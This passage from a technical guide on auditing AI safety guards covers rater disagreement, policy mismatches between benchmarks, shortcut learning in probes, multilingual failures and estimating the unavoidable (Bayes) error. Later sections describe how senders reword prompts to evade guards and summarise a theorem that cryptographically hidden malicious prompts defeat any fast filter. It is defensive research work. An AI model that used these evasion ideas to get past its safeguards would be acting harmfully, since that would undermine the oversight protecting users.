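A small panel of raters can't show whether a prompt divides people. If 60% of all possible raters would call a prompt unsafe, a panel of five will still vote 4–1 or 5–0 for "unsafe" about a third of the time. The estimated share of raters who would call it unsafe has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five raters, 11 with 20 and 5 with 100.

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). To get enough borderline cases, they used a language model to write 11 versions of each of 5,692 seed prompts, rising in steps from plainly harmless (0.0) to plainly harmful (1.0). They then used an algorithm to select the 150 prompts, aiming to take 64% from the three middle levels and 2% from the two ends.

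Disagreement was highest at levels 0.4 to 0.8, the middle and upper middle of the scale. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because the team excluded eight people who failed attention checks, and the rest rated three plainly harmful control prompts 92 on average and three harmless ones 7.

Features of the prompt, such as the kind of harm and the values at stake, explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. Traits of the rater, including demographics, moral values and empathy, explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

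Raters can differ by more than the 2.3% suggests, because a model based on traits misses disagreements between people of the same age, education and politics. When the team replaced its prompt features with 70 features drawn from a language model's internal activations, the explained share rose only to 39.1%. Much of the remainder probably comes from people judging identical text differently. Some must also come from individual raters being inconsistent, which the data can't isolate because everyone rated each prompt once.

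Forcing such prompts into two classes works badly. Li and colleagues compared WildGuard's output with the human ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A verdict of 0 or 1 is always far from a rating near the middle, and WildGuard's yes-or-no verdicts were off by 0.40 on average, compared with 0.39 for random numbers. Its probabilities did slightly better, at 0.36.

These results don't show how much disagreement a deployed guard would face, because the selection favored borderline prompts and raters were told to use their own values. Raters who apply a written policy should agree more often.

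Even raters with relevant expertise often disagree about harm. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four people with lived experience of disability rated 175 prompts for disability-related harm on a five-point scale. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The four raters' median scores ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. They seem to have disagreed more about how severe each category was than about which categories were worse. If they had given yes-or-no labels instead, a strict rater and a lenient one would have contradicted each other. When pairs of these raters gave yes-or-no labels to chatbot responses, they disagreed on 27.2% of them.

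An audit can check whether raters use different thresholds for calling a prompt harmful by having them rate prompts on a scale and subtracting each rater's average from their ratings. If most of the disagreement disappears, the raters are using different thresholds, and a few worked examples in the policy may help them agree on one.

Disagreement that persists with more raters may still be removable. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement, all of which a majority vote hides. If raters misunderstand the task, the operator needs better instructions and quality control. If the policy is unclear, the operator needs to rewrite it. If people hold different values, the operator has to decide how to take account of them.

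Asking raters to explain themselves is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. One study instead fitted a small set of rules to each rater's labels, such as "unsafe if the text mentions X and Y", and compared the rules across raters. It covered 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters had misread the task and marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user's message was harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy didn't specify whether that was acceptable. These examples concern replies, but raters of prompts can misread the task in a similar way if some judge the request and others judge the answer they imagine.

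Disagreement caused by unclear wording is hard to separate from disagreement caused by differing values, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. An auditor can test the wording by rewriting the disputed clause and collecting new labels. If the labelers now agree, the unclear wording caused the disagreement. If they still disagree and all of them have understood the rule, the operator can still choose one answer for the guard to learn, though some users will think it wrong. The amount of disagreement that remains can also help to estimate the Bayes error.

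### Policies differ

Two projects can give the same prompt opposite labels, even when the raters within each project agree completely, because the projects follow different policies. A guard that learns one policy then appears to make errors when tested on the other. Results for Qwen3Guard show this because the guard has a middle label, "controversial", which its developers derived from conflicts between differently trained models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness may depend on context or the application. The guard treats controversial prompts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The table gives F1 for the 8-billion-parameter version on English prompts.

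| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |

Switching from loose to strict costs 13.9 points on ToxicChat and gains 15.4 on Aegis. The switch changes the verdict only on controversial prompts, so those prompts must have different labels in the two benchmarks. The definition of F1 shows how different. Let P be the number of unsafe prompts in a benchmark, M the number that the guard flags in loose mode, and T the number of flagged prompts that are unsafe. The loose F1 is then 2T/(P + M). Strict mode also flags the k controversial prompts, and a share u of those carry the label "unsafe":

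$$F1_{\text{strict}} = \frac{2T + 2uk}{P + M + k}$$

The strict F1 is a weighted average of the loose F1 and 2u, so it lies between them. On ToxicChat the strict F1 is lower than the loose F1, so 2u must be below 0.689, which means that fewer than 35% of the controversial prompts are labelled "unsafe". On Aegis the strict F1 is higher, so 2u must be above 0.914, and more than 45% of the controversial prompts are labelled "unsafe". Neither mode is best for both datasets, because counting controversial prompts as safe gives a higher F1 on ToxicChat but a lower one on Aegis.

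The obvious explanation is that the benchmarks follow different policies, as the Qwen Team notes safety datasets often do. The mix of prompts could also contribute. Few of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, so even under the same policy, its borderline prompts may more often come from people with harmless aims. Relabelling the controversial prompts from both benchmarks under one written policy would separate the two explanations. If ToxicChat still had the smaller unsafe share, the mix of prompts would account for at least part of the difference.

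The choice of mode also affects rankings. Qwen3Guard's reported average of 90.0 uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0 in the same table. An operator with a single policy will probably get results closer to the lower averages.

A builder can remove most of this overlap, because a deployed guard has to satisfy only one policy at a time. The first step is to write down what that policy requires for each disputed kind of prompt, and the second is to relabel any borrowed test data to match.

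### The purpose is not visible in the text

"How much is a fatal dose?" is another prompt from GLiGuard's list of questionable labels. The benchmark labels it safe, the guard flagged it, and Zaratiana and colleagues agree with the guard. But a nursing student, a crime writer, a worried parent and someone in danger could all send it. It is a dual-use prompt, meaning that people send the same words for legitimate and harmful purposes. If the policy depends on the purpose, neither label is right every time someone sends the prompt.

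To test whether missing context is the cause, an auditor writes a few realistic contexts for the prompt and has people label it with each one. Suppose nearly everyone labels it "safe" after a message about a pharmacology exam and "unsafe" after a message about a relative's inheritance. The raters then agree about the policy, and the prompt alone lacks the fact they need to apply it. If they still disagree when they know the purpose, the cause is the policy or their values.

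Whether this overlap can be removed depends on what context the product can give the guard. The Aegis 2.0 fragments came from longer dialogues, so passing the earlier turns to the guard might resolve the ambiguity in many of them. An anonymous user's first message may come with no useful context, and then the ambiguity remains part of the Bayes error as long as the policy depends on the user's purpose.

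The share of raters who call a dual-use prompt unsafe can be far from the prompt's posterior, η. If 40% of raters call the lock question unsafe, the share of people asking it who plan a burglary might still be 2% or 60%, and adding more raters would not reveal it. Finding that share requires evidence about the people who send the prompt, such as what they write next.

### The classifier has not learned the pattern

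Sometimes a prompt contains enough for a person to judge it, but the classifier has learned the wrong cue. Tests on prompts like the training data can miss this. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied probes, small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations. Each probe learned from one set of harmless prompts and one set of harmful ones, and the probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets.

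The probes did much worse on new datasets. The researchers put the loss at 15 to 99 percentage points, but in their detailed results, accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on new harmless prompts and by 56 to 99 points on two new sets of harmful ones, HarmBench and AdvBench. Some probes recognized almost none of the new harmful prompts. One possible reason is that both harmful sets consist largely of commands, as did the harmless training set, so the probes may have treated a command as a sign of safety.

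Several control experiments point to such surface cues. The first replaced the probes with a naive Bayes classifier, which counts only words and short word sequences. It was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, and mostly above 95%. The probes' high accuracy on familiar data is therefore not evidence that they had learned to recognize harm, though this result doesn't prove that they relied on the same words.

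In the second experiment, a language model replaced the dangerous content of harmful prompts but kept their grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes recognized only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. The same model then paraphrased cleaned prompts from two of the datasets, changing the phrasing but keeping the meaning harmless. The probes recognized 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as harmless. Since both versions were harmless, the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms.

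Individual words mattered too. On XSTest's safe prompts with alarming words, the probes' false positive rate was 40% to 80%.

The probes were trained on only one harmless and one harmful dataset, so style matched the label almost perfectly, and nothing in training discouraged the probes from relying on style. The experiments don't show that a model's activations lack information about harm, or that a probe trained on many styles would fail the same way.

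An auditor can use the cleaning experiment as a quick check on any guard. For an unsafe prompt, the auditor swaps the dangerous object for a harmless one and leaves the rest alone. If the log-odds hardly move, the guard is probably responding to the form of the request. For a safe prompt with an alarming word, the auditor replaces the word with a neutral synonym. A large drop in the score means that the word accounted for most of the original score.

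Retraining the guard gives stronger evidence. The builder collects perhaps 100 safe and unsafe prompts that resemble the problem cases, trains on half and scores the other half. Both kinds are needed because if every new example about locks is safe, the guard may learn to pass all prompts about locks, including unsafe ones. It also helps to train a second copy on 50 unrelated examples. If only the copy trained on similar examples improves, the guard hadn't learned that pattern before. A failure to improve is harder to interpret, because 50 examples may be too few or the model too small.

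### Prompts in other languages

Guards often do worse outside English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of guards it tested scored highest in English, so testing only in English would hide the problem. Much of the gap seems to come from patterns the guards haven't learned. According to *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), WildGuard's F1 on a multilingual set of prompts was 88.8 in English and 52.8 in Arabic, while the multilingual PolyGuard scored 88.9 and 85.4. PolyGuard's developers made the test set, which may favor their model, but the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard did equally well in strict mode, with 89.3 and 85.5. So the Arabic prompts contain enough information to classify most of them correctly, and suitable training data probably closes much of the gap.

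Still, a weak result in another language can have any of the five causes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate some of them. They studied whether chat models refuse harmful requests, not how guards classify them, but their method of breaking down the failures is useful for guards as well. The data covered 61 configurations of chat models and 315 prompts in each of 10 languages. The team modelled the probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L as

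$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1+e^(−x)). The first bracket describes the model: θ is its general safety and δ an adjustment for the language. The second describes the difficulty: β belongs to the prompt in English, γ to the language as a whole, and τ is whatever extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A large γ suggests a general weakness in a language, while a large τ singles out a prompt for someone to read.

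Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 from the Grok family and all four from DeepSeek. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so poor translation does not generally account for it.

The team found six severe mistranslations among the most extreme prompts, including one in which "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". If a benchmark keeps the "unsafe" label on such a translation, the label is wrong and a guard that passes the prompt is right. Native speakers also reviewed 30 extreme prompts with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. A language model rated 45 of the 315 English originals as benign or mostly harmless, although the benchmark presents them all as attacks.

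An auditor can score the same prompt in English and in translation and compare the log-odds. A native speaker should check the translation before the auditor attributes any difference to the guard. Scoring a few English paraphrases also helps, since any rewording can change the score. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, used this control on guards that judge an AI agent's actions. They found that guards with unstable verdicts changed them more often after translation than after English rewording.

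### One prompt through the audit

Li and colleagues gave the model that wrote their prompts an example for the middle of the harm scale, a question about how to open a basic lock without lock-picks, perhaps with everyday items. In their notes, they describe its intent as ambiguous and mark it as potentially dual-use. Suppose a builder includes a similar question in a set of hard negatives, labeled "safe". The guard gives it log-odds of 2.5 (a score of 0.92), which is above the threshold of 2, so the question counts as a false positive. All the numbers in this example are invented.

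Five people relabel the question without seeing the old label, and three say "unsafe". That vote is too close to show that the old label is wrong, so the auditor asks 15 more people. The total is now 9 "unsafe" and 11 "safe", so people do seem to disagree about the question.

The policy forbids the assistant from helping with break-ins but gives no further detail. Some raters take this to cover any method of opening a lock without a key, while others think it applies only when the user mentions a crime. The operator rewrites the clause to allow help only with locks the user has a right to open. All 20 raters understand the new rule, but they split 10 to 10 because they can't tell from the question whose lock it is.

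The auditor then adds context. After a message in which the user is locked out of their own shed, 19 of the 20 say "safe". After one in which the user mentions that a neighbor is away until Sunday, 18 say "unsafe". The rule is clear enough once the context indicates the user's purpose, which the prompt alone left out.

The guard could still have a fault. The builder adds 50 lock questions to the training data, some from owners and some from intruders, each with the purpose stated. On held-back questions of the same kind, the owners' prompts now average log-odds of −3 and the intruders' +4. The bare question drops from 2.5 to 0.3, so retraining evidently removed the part of its score that came from the subject of locks. The question no longer exceeds the threshold, but it still lies between the two groups, and burglars who ask it in those words will get through. More lock questions in the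 training data won't change that. The guard would need the earlier conversation as input, or the operator would have to choose a rule that doesn't depend on whose lock it is.

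## Estimate the error that no classifier could avoid

An audit can show that a particular question, such as the one about the lock, will stay in the overlap however long a builder trains the guard, but not how much of the guard's total error comes from such questions. If a guard is wrong on 8% of prompts and the Bayes error is 7%, further training can reduce its error by at most one percentage point. If the Bayes error is 1%, training could reduce it by up to seven.

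### Average the smaller share of votes

The Bayes error is the average of min(η, 1−η), so anyone who knew η for a random sample of prompts could simply compute it. Ishida and colleagues proposed doing this with soft labels, which give the probability that a prompt is unsafe instead of a plain "safe" or "unsafe". For n prompts with soft labels c₁ to cₙ, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{Bayes error}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\{c_i,\,1-c_i\}$$

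The calculation needs only the soft labels, not a classifier or the prompt text, which helps when the prompts are private. If the soft labels are exact, the estimate is right on average. With 1,000 prompts, it is within 2.1 percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time, and with 10,000 prompts, within 0.7 points.

Exact soft labels don't exist for prompts, so the usual substitute is the share of raters who call a prompt unsafe. Here is an invented example with 20 raters per prompt.

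| Prompt | "Unsafe" votes | Share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long do I boil an egg? | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| How do I kill a stuck process? | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| How do I open a basic lock without a key? | 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| How much of this medicine is a fatal dose? | 12 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Write an email that looks like it came from a bank. | 13 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
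| How can I read my partner's messages in secret? | 17 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Give me instructions for a bomb. | 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The contributions add up to 1.65, and dividing by 8 gives an estimate of 20.6%. The best possible classifier gives each prompt the label that most raters chose, and a rater picked at random would still disagree with it about one time in five. Nearly three quarters of the total comes from the prompts about the lock, the fatal dose and the bank email.

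Some operators delete harmless prompts and keep only the violations. Ishida and colleagues derive a version for that case, which needs the soft label r of each unsafe prompt and the base rate θ:

$$\text{Bayes error} = \theta\,\Big(1 - \text{average of } \max\{0,\; 2 - 1/r\}\Big)$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, 143 were unsafe. The 95 with η = 0.95 each contribute 0.947 to the average and the other 48 contribute nothing, so the average is 0.629. The formula gives 0.143 × (1 − 0.629), or 5.3%, the same Bayes error as before.

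### How many raters each prompt needs

Small panels make the estimate too low on average. If a prompt would split the whole population of raters evenly, its true contribution is 0.5. A panel of three raters would agree on that prompt a quarter of the time, which contributes 0, and split 2–1 the rest of the time, which contributes a third. The average is 0.25, half the true value. A single rater always contributes 0, so a dataset with one label per prompt would seem to have no unavoidable error.

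The table shows the average contribution for three prompts, which 50%, 40% and 5% of all raters would call unsafe.

| Raters per prompt | 50% | 40% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.050 |
| True contribution | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.050 |

Almost all of the bias comes from prompts near an even split. On these prompts, the majority of a small panel often falls on the wrong side by chance, and the formula always counts the smaller side. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because they are biased in the same way.

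Ushio and colleagues proved that this bias is never upward and put a limit on its size. For a prompt with m raters, the expected shortfall is at most the smaller of

$$\frac{\eta(1-\eta)}{m\,|2\eta-1|} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2m}}$$

where η is the share of all raters who would call the prompt unsafe. The first limit is small for clear prompts and halves when the number of raters doubles. Near an even split only the second limit is of use, and halving it takes four times as many raters.

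They illustrate the gain with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 10,000 of which have labels from about 50 people each. The limit that Ishida and colleagues proved earlier allowed a bias of up to 55.7 percentage points. The new limit is 0.28 points, about 200 times tighter, but the calculation relies on a classifier that errs on only 0.05% of the images. The Bayes error can't exceed that 0.05%, so the new limit is still more than five times the largest possible Bayes error. For a guard that errs on 10% of prompts, the same formula allows a bias of about 6.6 points with 50 raters. With five raters it allows more than 10 points, which is uninformative because the Bayes error can't exceed the guard's 10% error rate. The actual bias is usually well below these limits.

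A single estimate of the unavoidable error deserves little trust when each item has only about three raters, because the result can vary fourfold with the choice of method. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examined a real dataset in which an average of 3.4 people marked the emotions in each comment. The estimators of Ishida and Ushio both put the unavoidable error at 2.7% per label. A correction that uses the pattern of votes across the whole dataset raised it to 3.7%, and a different correction gave 11.2%.

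Ishida and colleagues point out that the bias disappears if someone knows whether most raters would call each prompt safe or unsafe. The builder can then count the share of votes against that majority, which is right on average even with one vote per prompt. Nobody knows the true majority in practice, but a builder can approximate it by splitting each panel in two. The first half's majority vote is the prediction, and the builder counts the share of votes in the second half that disagree with it. This estimate is too high on average, because the first half sometimes picks the wrong side. For the prompt that 40% of raters would call unsafe, the true value is 0.40. The plain formula gives 0.24 on average with three votes, while a split into two groups of three gives 0.47.

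### Why calibrated scores are not enough

Hiring 20 people per prompt is expensive. Using the guard's own scores in the formula would be cheaper, but an overconfident guard would make the Bayes error look too small. When Ishida and colleagues used neural networks' own scores on four artificial datasets, the estimates tended to be too low on three of them.

Calibrating the scores first removes that problem, but the formula can still overestimate the Bayes error. Ushio and colleagues show this with a perfectly calibrated classifier that scores every input at the base rate. If two equally common classes don't overlap, every score is 0.5, so the formula returns 50% even though the Bayes error is 0.

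The example is extreme, but the same thing happens with any calibrated guard. If prompts with a score of 0.8 are unsafe 80% of the time, a guard that flags them all is wrong about 20% of them. Averaging min(s, 1−s) over calibrated scores therefore gives the guard's error rate at a threshold of 0.5. This error rate is an upper limit on the Bayes error, but the builder could have found it by counting the guard's mistakes.

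Votes can be distorted too. Raters may be stricter than the policy, and the share of raters who call a prompt unsafe can differ from the share of people sending it who mean harm.

### Isotonic calibration, step by step

Ushio and colleagues offer a way to correct distorted soft labels. It needs one additional label per prompt for the outcome the builder wants to predict. For a guard, an investigator could supply this label by reading the rest of the conversation and working out what one sender of the prompt wanted.

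Suppose an investigator does this for the eight prompts above. The people who asked about the lock, the partner's messages and the bomb meant harm. The question about the fatal dose was for a pharmacology exam, the bank email was for staff training, and the other three senders also meant no harm. Isotonic calibration then fits a function with three steps.

1. Sort the prompts by their share of "unsafe" votes. In the order of the table, with 1 for unsafe, the investigator's labels are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.
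2. Find the sequence that never decreases and has the smallest squared distance from these labels. Wherever the labels fall, this means averaging neighbors. The 1 for the lock stands before two 0s, so all three become 1/3, and the sequence is now 0, 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1.
3. Put the new values into the formula. Three prompts contribute 1/3 each and the rest contribute 0, so the estimate is 1/8, or 12.5%.

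Eight prompts are far too few for a reliable estimate. If the person who asked about the lock had been harmless, the labels would already have been in order and the estimate would have been 0. The guaranteed bound on the estimate's error is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of prompts, so halving the bound takes eight times as many.

The guarantee also holds only if the votes rank the prompts correctly. If more raters call prompt A unsafe than prompt B, a larger share of A's senders must really mean harm. The votes can still be too harsh, too lenient or too cautious. Ushio and colleagues extend the result to votes that also contain random noise, though this adds an error that grows with the noise.

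### How well the correction works

Ushio and colleagues first tested the method on 10,000 artificial points from two overlapping clusters, for which the true Bayes error is about 7.7%. They pushed the soft labels towards the middle, as raters who avoid extreme scores might. The estimate from these distorted labels was far too high, but isotonic calibration brought it close to the true value.

The true Bayes error of real data is unknown, so they used a test called FeeBee, which replaces a random share of the labels with coin flips. If the share is 20%, the new Bayes error must be 80% of the old one plus 10 points. The old one is between 0 and the error of the best known classifier, so the new one also has a known range. An estimator's score is how far its estimates fall outside that range, averaged over many noise levels.

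On six datasets of images, sentence pairs and peer reviews, isotonic calibration missed by 0.01 to 0.31 percentage points. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the labels, did about equally well. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve, missed by up to 8.8 points. A large miss rules a method out, but a small one doesn't prove that an estimate is right, because every value inside the range passes.

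The peer reviews are structured most like content moderation. Several reviewers score each paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and someone else then accepts or rejects it, much as a policy team might rule on a prompt after several raters have voted. Ishida and colleagues had earlier applied Platt scaling to the same kind of data and estimated a Bayes error of 6.8% to 9.6%, depending on the year.

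Ushio and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong ranking by shuffling the artificial labels by increasing amounts. The estimates stayed almost indistinguishable from the true values as long as fewer than 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order. When the soft labels came from 50 votes each, the estimates from isotonic calibration were less accurate but still fairly close.

Votes on prompts may well get the order wrong more often than that. A question about a fatal dose sounds alarming even if most people who ask it are students, while a stalker's question about when a neighbor gets home can sound innocent. Isotonic calibration then averages prompts that have different values of η, which makes the estimate too high in a large sample. A builder can check for this problem by comparing topics. Suppose about 60% of raters call certain drug questions and certain weapon questions unsafe, but investigators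 find harmful intent behind 5% of the drug questions and 50% of the weapon questions. The votes don't rank these prompts correctly, so the builder should calibrate each topic separately.

### What the estimate is relative to

The plain estimate from votes gives the lowest possible error in predicting one randomly chosen rater's label, which few operators want to predict. Inoshita distinguishes this target from two others, the majority vote of a panel and the full distribution of votes, because an error estimate for one can be badly wrong for another.

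If 60% of all raters would call a prompt unsafe, a classifier that answers "unsafe" disagrees with a random rater 40% of the time. It disagrees with the majority of a fresh panel of five 32% of the time, and with the majority of a panel of 101 about 2% of the time. It never disagrees with the majority of all raters. The raters disagree with each other equally in all four cases. If the majority vote is the official answer for each of the eight prompts, the unavoidable error falls from 20.6% to 0.

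A written policy can also bring the unavoidable error close to 0 if the words of a prompt are enough to decide every case under it. If the policy depends on the sender's purpose, the error may be lower or higher than the raters' votes suggest. For example, suppose every rater calls a question about alarm systems safe, but 30% of the people who ask it are burglars. The error estimated from votes is 0 for that question, but the error under the policy is 0.3, because a classifier that sees only the words has to give everyone who asks it the same label.

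A guard can appear to beat the minimum possible error if that minimum was estimated for different labels from those used to test the guard. Ishida and colleagues found an image classifier whose error on CIFAR-10 was below the estimated minimum. The estimate came from the votes of raters who saw the photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labelers had, in effect, seen them at full size. The raters were therefore less sure, and their votes overstated the uncertainty of the official labels. When they tested the classifier on labels drawn from the raters' votes, its error was equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above it.

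For a set of clothing pictures, the estimated minimum error was 3.5% and a simple network's error was 3.9%, so at most about 0.4 percentage points remained to gain. The comparison was valid because the estimate and the test labels were drawn from the same votes. With prompts, it would not be valid if raters saw a single message but the test labels came from people who had read the whole dialogue.

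Inoshita stresses that the estimate also depends on who the raters are, what guidelines they follow and which labels they can choose from. Careless raters raise it, because an accidental label looks the same as a real disagreement. Inoshita's results for offensive language come closest in this work to testing a guard. Five people had judged each of 10,753 texts, and a publicly available classifier disagreed with a random rater's label 33.2% of the time. After a correction for careless votes, the lowest estimate of the unavoidable error was 13.7%, or 41% of the classifier's error. Two other methods put that share at 62% and 64%. The classifier had not been trained on this dataset, so a better one would have a smaller total error, and the unavoidable part would be a larger share of it.

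### Match the estimate to real traffic

The estimate depends on which prompts are in the sample, and researchers who study disagreement deliberately collect borderline ones, as PLURIHARMS did. Suppose the unavoidable error averages 1% on everyday prompts and 35% on borderline prompts. In a sample that is half borderline, the estimate is 18%. If borderline prompts make up only 5% of the product's traffic, the unavoidable error on that traffic is 2.7%. A builder can correct for this by estimating the error for each group separately and weighting the groups by their share of traffic.

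Even with the right weights, the rule with the fewest errors may catch no unsafe prompts, because they are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are unsafe, and all 100 are in an ambiguous group of 1,000 prompts with η = 0.1. Flagging that group would cause 900 false alarms, while flagging nothing would cause only 100 errors. The Bayes error is therefore 0.1%, and a guard that does nothing achieves it. But flagging the group would catch every unsafe prompt at a false positive rate of 0.9%, which many operators would accept.

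Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, therefore estimate the best achievable values of two measures that work better when one class is rare. One is the balanced error rate, the average of the false positive rate and the miss rate. The other is AUROC. With base rate θ, and with η and η′ for two prompts drawn at random, the best values are

$$\text{balanced error}^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\min\left\{\frac{\eta}{\theta},\,\frac{1-\eta}{1-\theta}\right\}\right]$$

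$$\text{AUROC}^* = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\eta(1-\eta'),\,\eta'(1-\eta)\}\big]}{2\theta(1-\theta)}$$

For the 100,000 prompts, the best balanced error is 0.45%, compared with 50% for the guard that flags nothing. In the earlier example with three groups, the best balanced error is 6.6%. To reach it, a guard must flag the ambiguous middle group, which a guard that minimizes the plain error rate would let through. The best AUROC in that example is 0.957, so a guard that scores 0.95 on such traffic can improve by at most 0.007.

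Both formulas can use vote shares after isotonic calibration, but the estimates are less certain when unsafe prompts are rare. Even with exact soft labels and a known base rate of 0.1%, the proven 95% limit on the error in AUROC is 0.61 for a sample of 10,000 prompts. That limit is useless because the AUROC must lie between 0.5 and 1, a range of only 0.5. With a million prompts, the limit falls to 0.06.

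The estimate also changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile whenever η exceeds 0.1. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) extends the estimator to this case, in a setting where the cut-off also depends on a fairness requirement. That cut-off depends on quantities calculated from the same data, so the estimate is no longer right on average, even with good soft labels.

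### Senders can change their wording

All these estimates treat traffic as fixed, but some senders change their prompts in response to the guard. A burglar who gets a refusal may try again, claiming to be a locksmith. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, do this systematically.

In the first example, the top group contained 95 unsafe prompts and 5 safe ones, and the middle group contained 40 unsafe and 60 safe. Suppose 45 of the senders in the top group learn to word their requests like those in the middle group. The middle group now has 85 unsafe prompts and 60 safe ones, so the best rule flags the whole group and wrongly blocks the 60 safe ones. With 5 errors in the top group and 8 among everyday prompts, the Bayes error rises from 5.3% to 7.3%, even though the policy and the number of people with bad intentions haven't changed.

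This kind of imitation is limited because the wording also determines the answer. A burglar who copies a homework question gets an answer that doesn't help him break in. The imitation works only if it still gets him the information he needs. This is easiest with dual-use questions, where a locksmith and a burglar need the same answer.

Rewording can also defeat a guard without raising the Bayes error. A guard may misclassify a prompt in a disguise it has never seen, such as a strange code, but if no safe sender uses that disguise, the text still shows that the prompt is unsafe, and more training can fix the failure. To tell this kind of failure from a rise in the Bayes error, a builder has to collect new prompts after launch and repeat both the audit and the estimate.

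### A filter can lack time instead of information

The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier could achieve, however long it took to answer, but a real guard has to be quick. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can matter a great deal.

In Ball and colleagues' main theorem, a filter screens prompts for a powerful language model that its users don't trust. The filter's builder can send the model prompts and study the answers, but the working filter doesn't have full access to the model's internals. It must accept nearly all innocent prompts and run much faster than the model. They defend the speed condition by noting that anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead. Commercial guards usually meet this condition because they are far smaller than the models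 they protect.

The theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. For each source, there is a language model and an equally quick way of writing malicious prompts that make the model produce harmful output but that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, even for someone with many computers.

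Two further theorems cover slower filters, including ones that take longer than the model, provided they run in polynomial time, which is a very broad limit. These theorems need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and the proof relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. In the other, the model has a public key, and the proof relies on public-key encryption, the kind that protects web traffic. Ball and colleagues also prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, in settings where judging whether an answer is harmful is itself too hard.

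Ball and colleagues' theorem shows that no method can produce a fast and reliable prompt filter for every possible language model, because there is at least one model for which every fast filter fails. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe. They acknowledge that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real before. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in cryptocurrency through a flaw that many had considered theoretical. That is a good reason not to call a filter unbreakable, but it isn't evidence that a model now in use has the weakness.

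The theorem gives no error rate for ordinary traffic. Prompts about locks and medicines are ambiguous because the text doesn't state their purpose, not because people hide instructions in cryptographic puzzles. In the main theorem, the harmful instruction is in the prompt, and a filter with enough time could find it. The Bayes error for such prompts could be close to 0 even though every fast guard fails on them, so no estimate based on votes would reveal the problem.

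## Choose and label the training data

Better training data can close part of the gap between a guard's error rate and the Bayes error, but some changes to the data only trade one kind of error for another. For example, doubling the number of safe examples usually reduces false positives but increases missed attacks. It moves every prompt's log-odds by about the same amount, so raising the threshold would have much the same effect without retraining. Other changes separate safe and unsafe prompts better, which raises recall at the same false positive rate. Comparing the old and new guards' recall at the same false positive rate, on the same held-out prompts, shows which kind of change has occurred. Comparing them at the default threshold of 0.5 mixes the two effects.

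### Break the link between single words and labels

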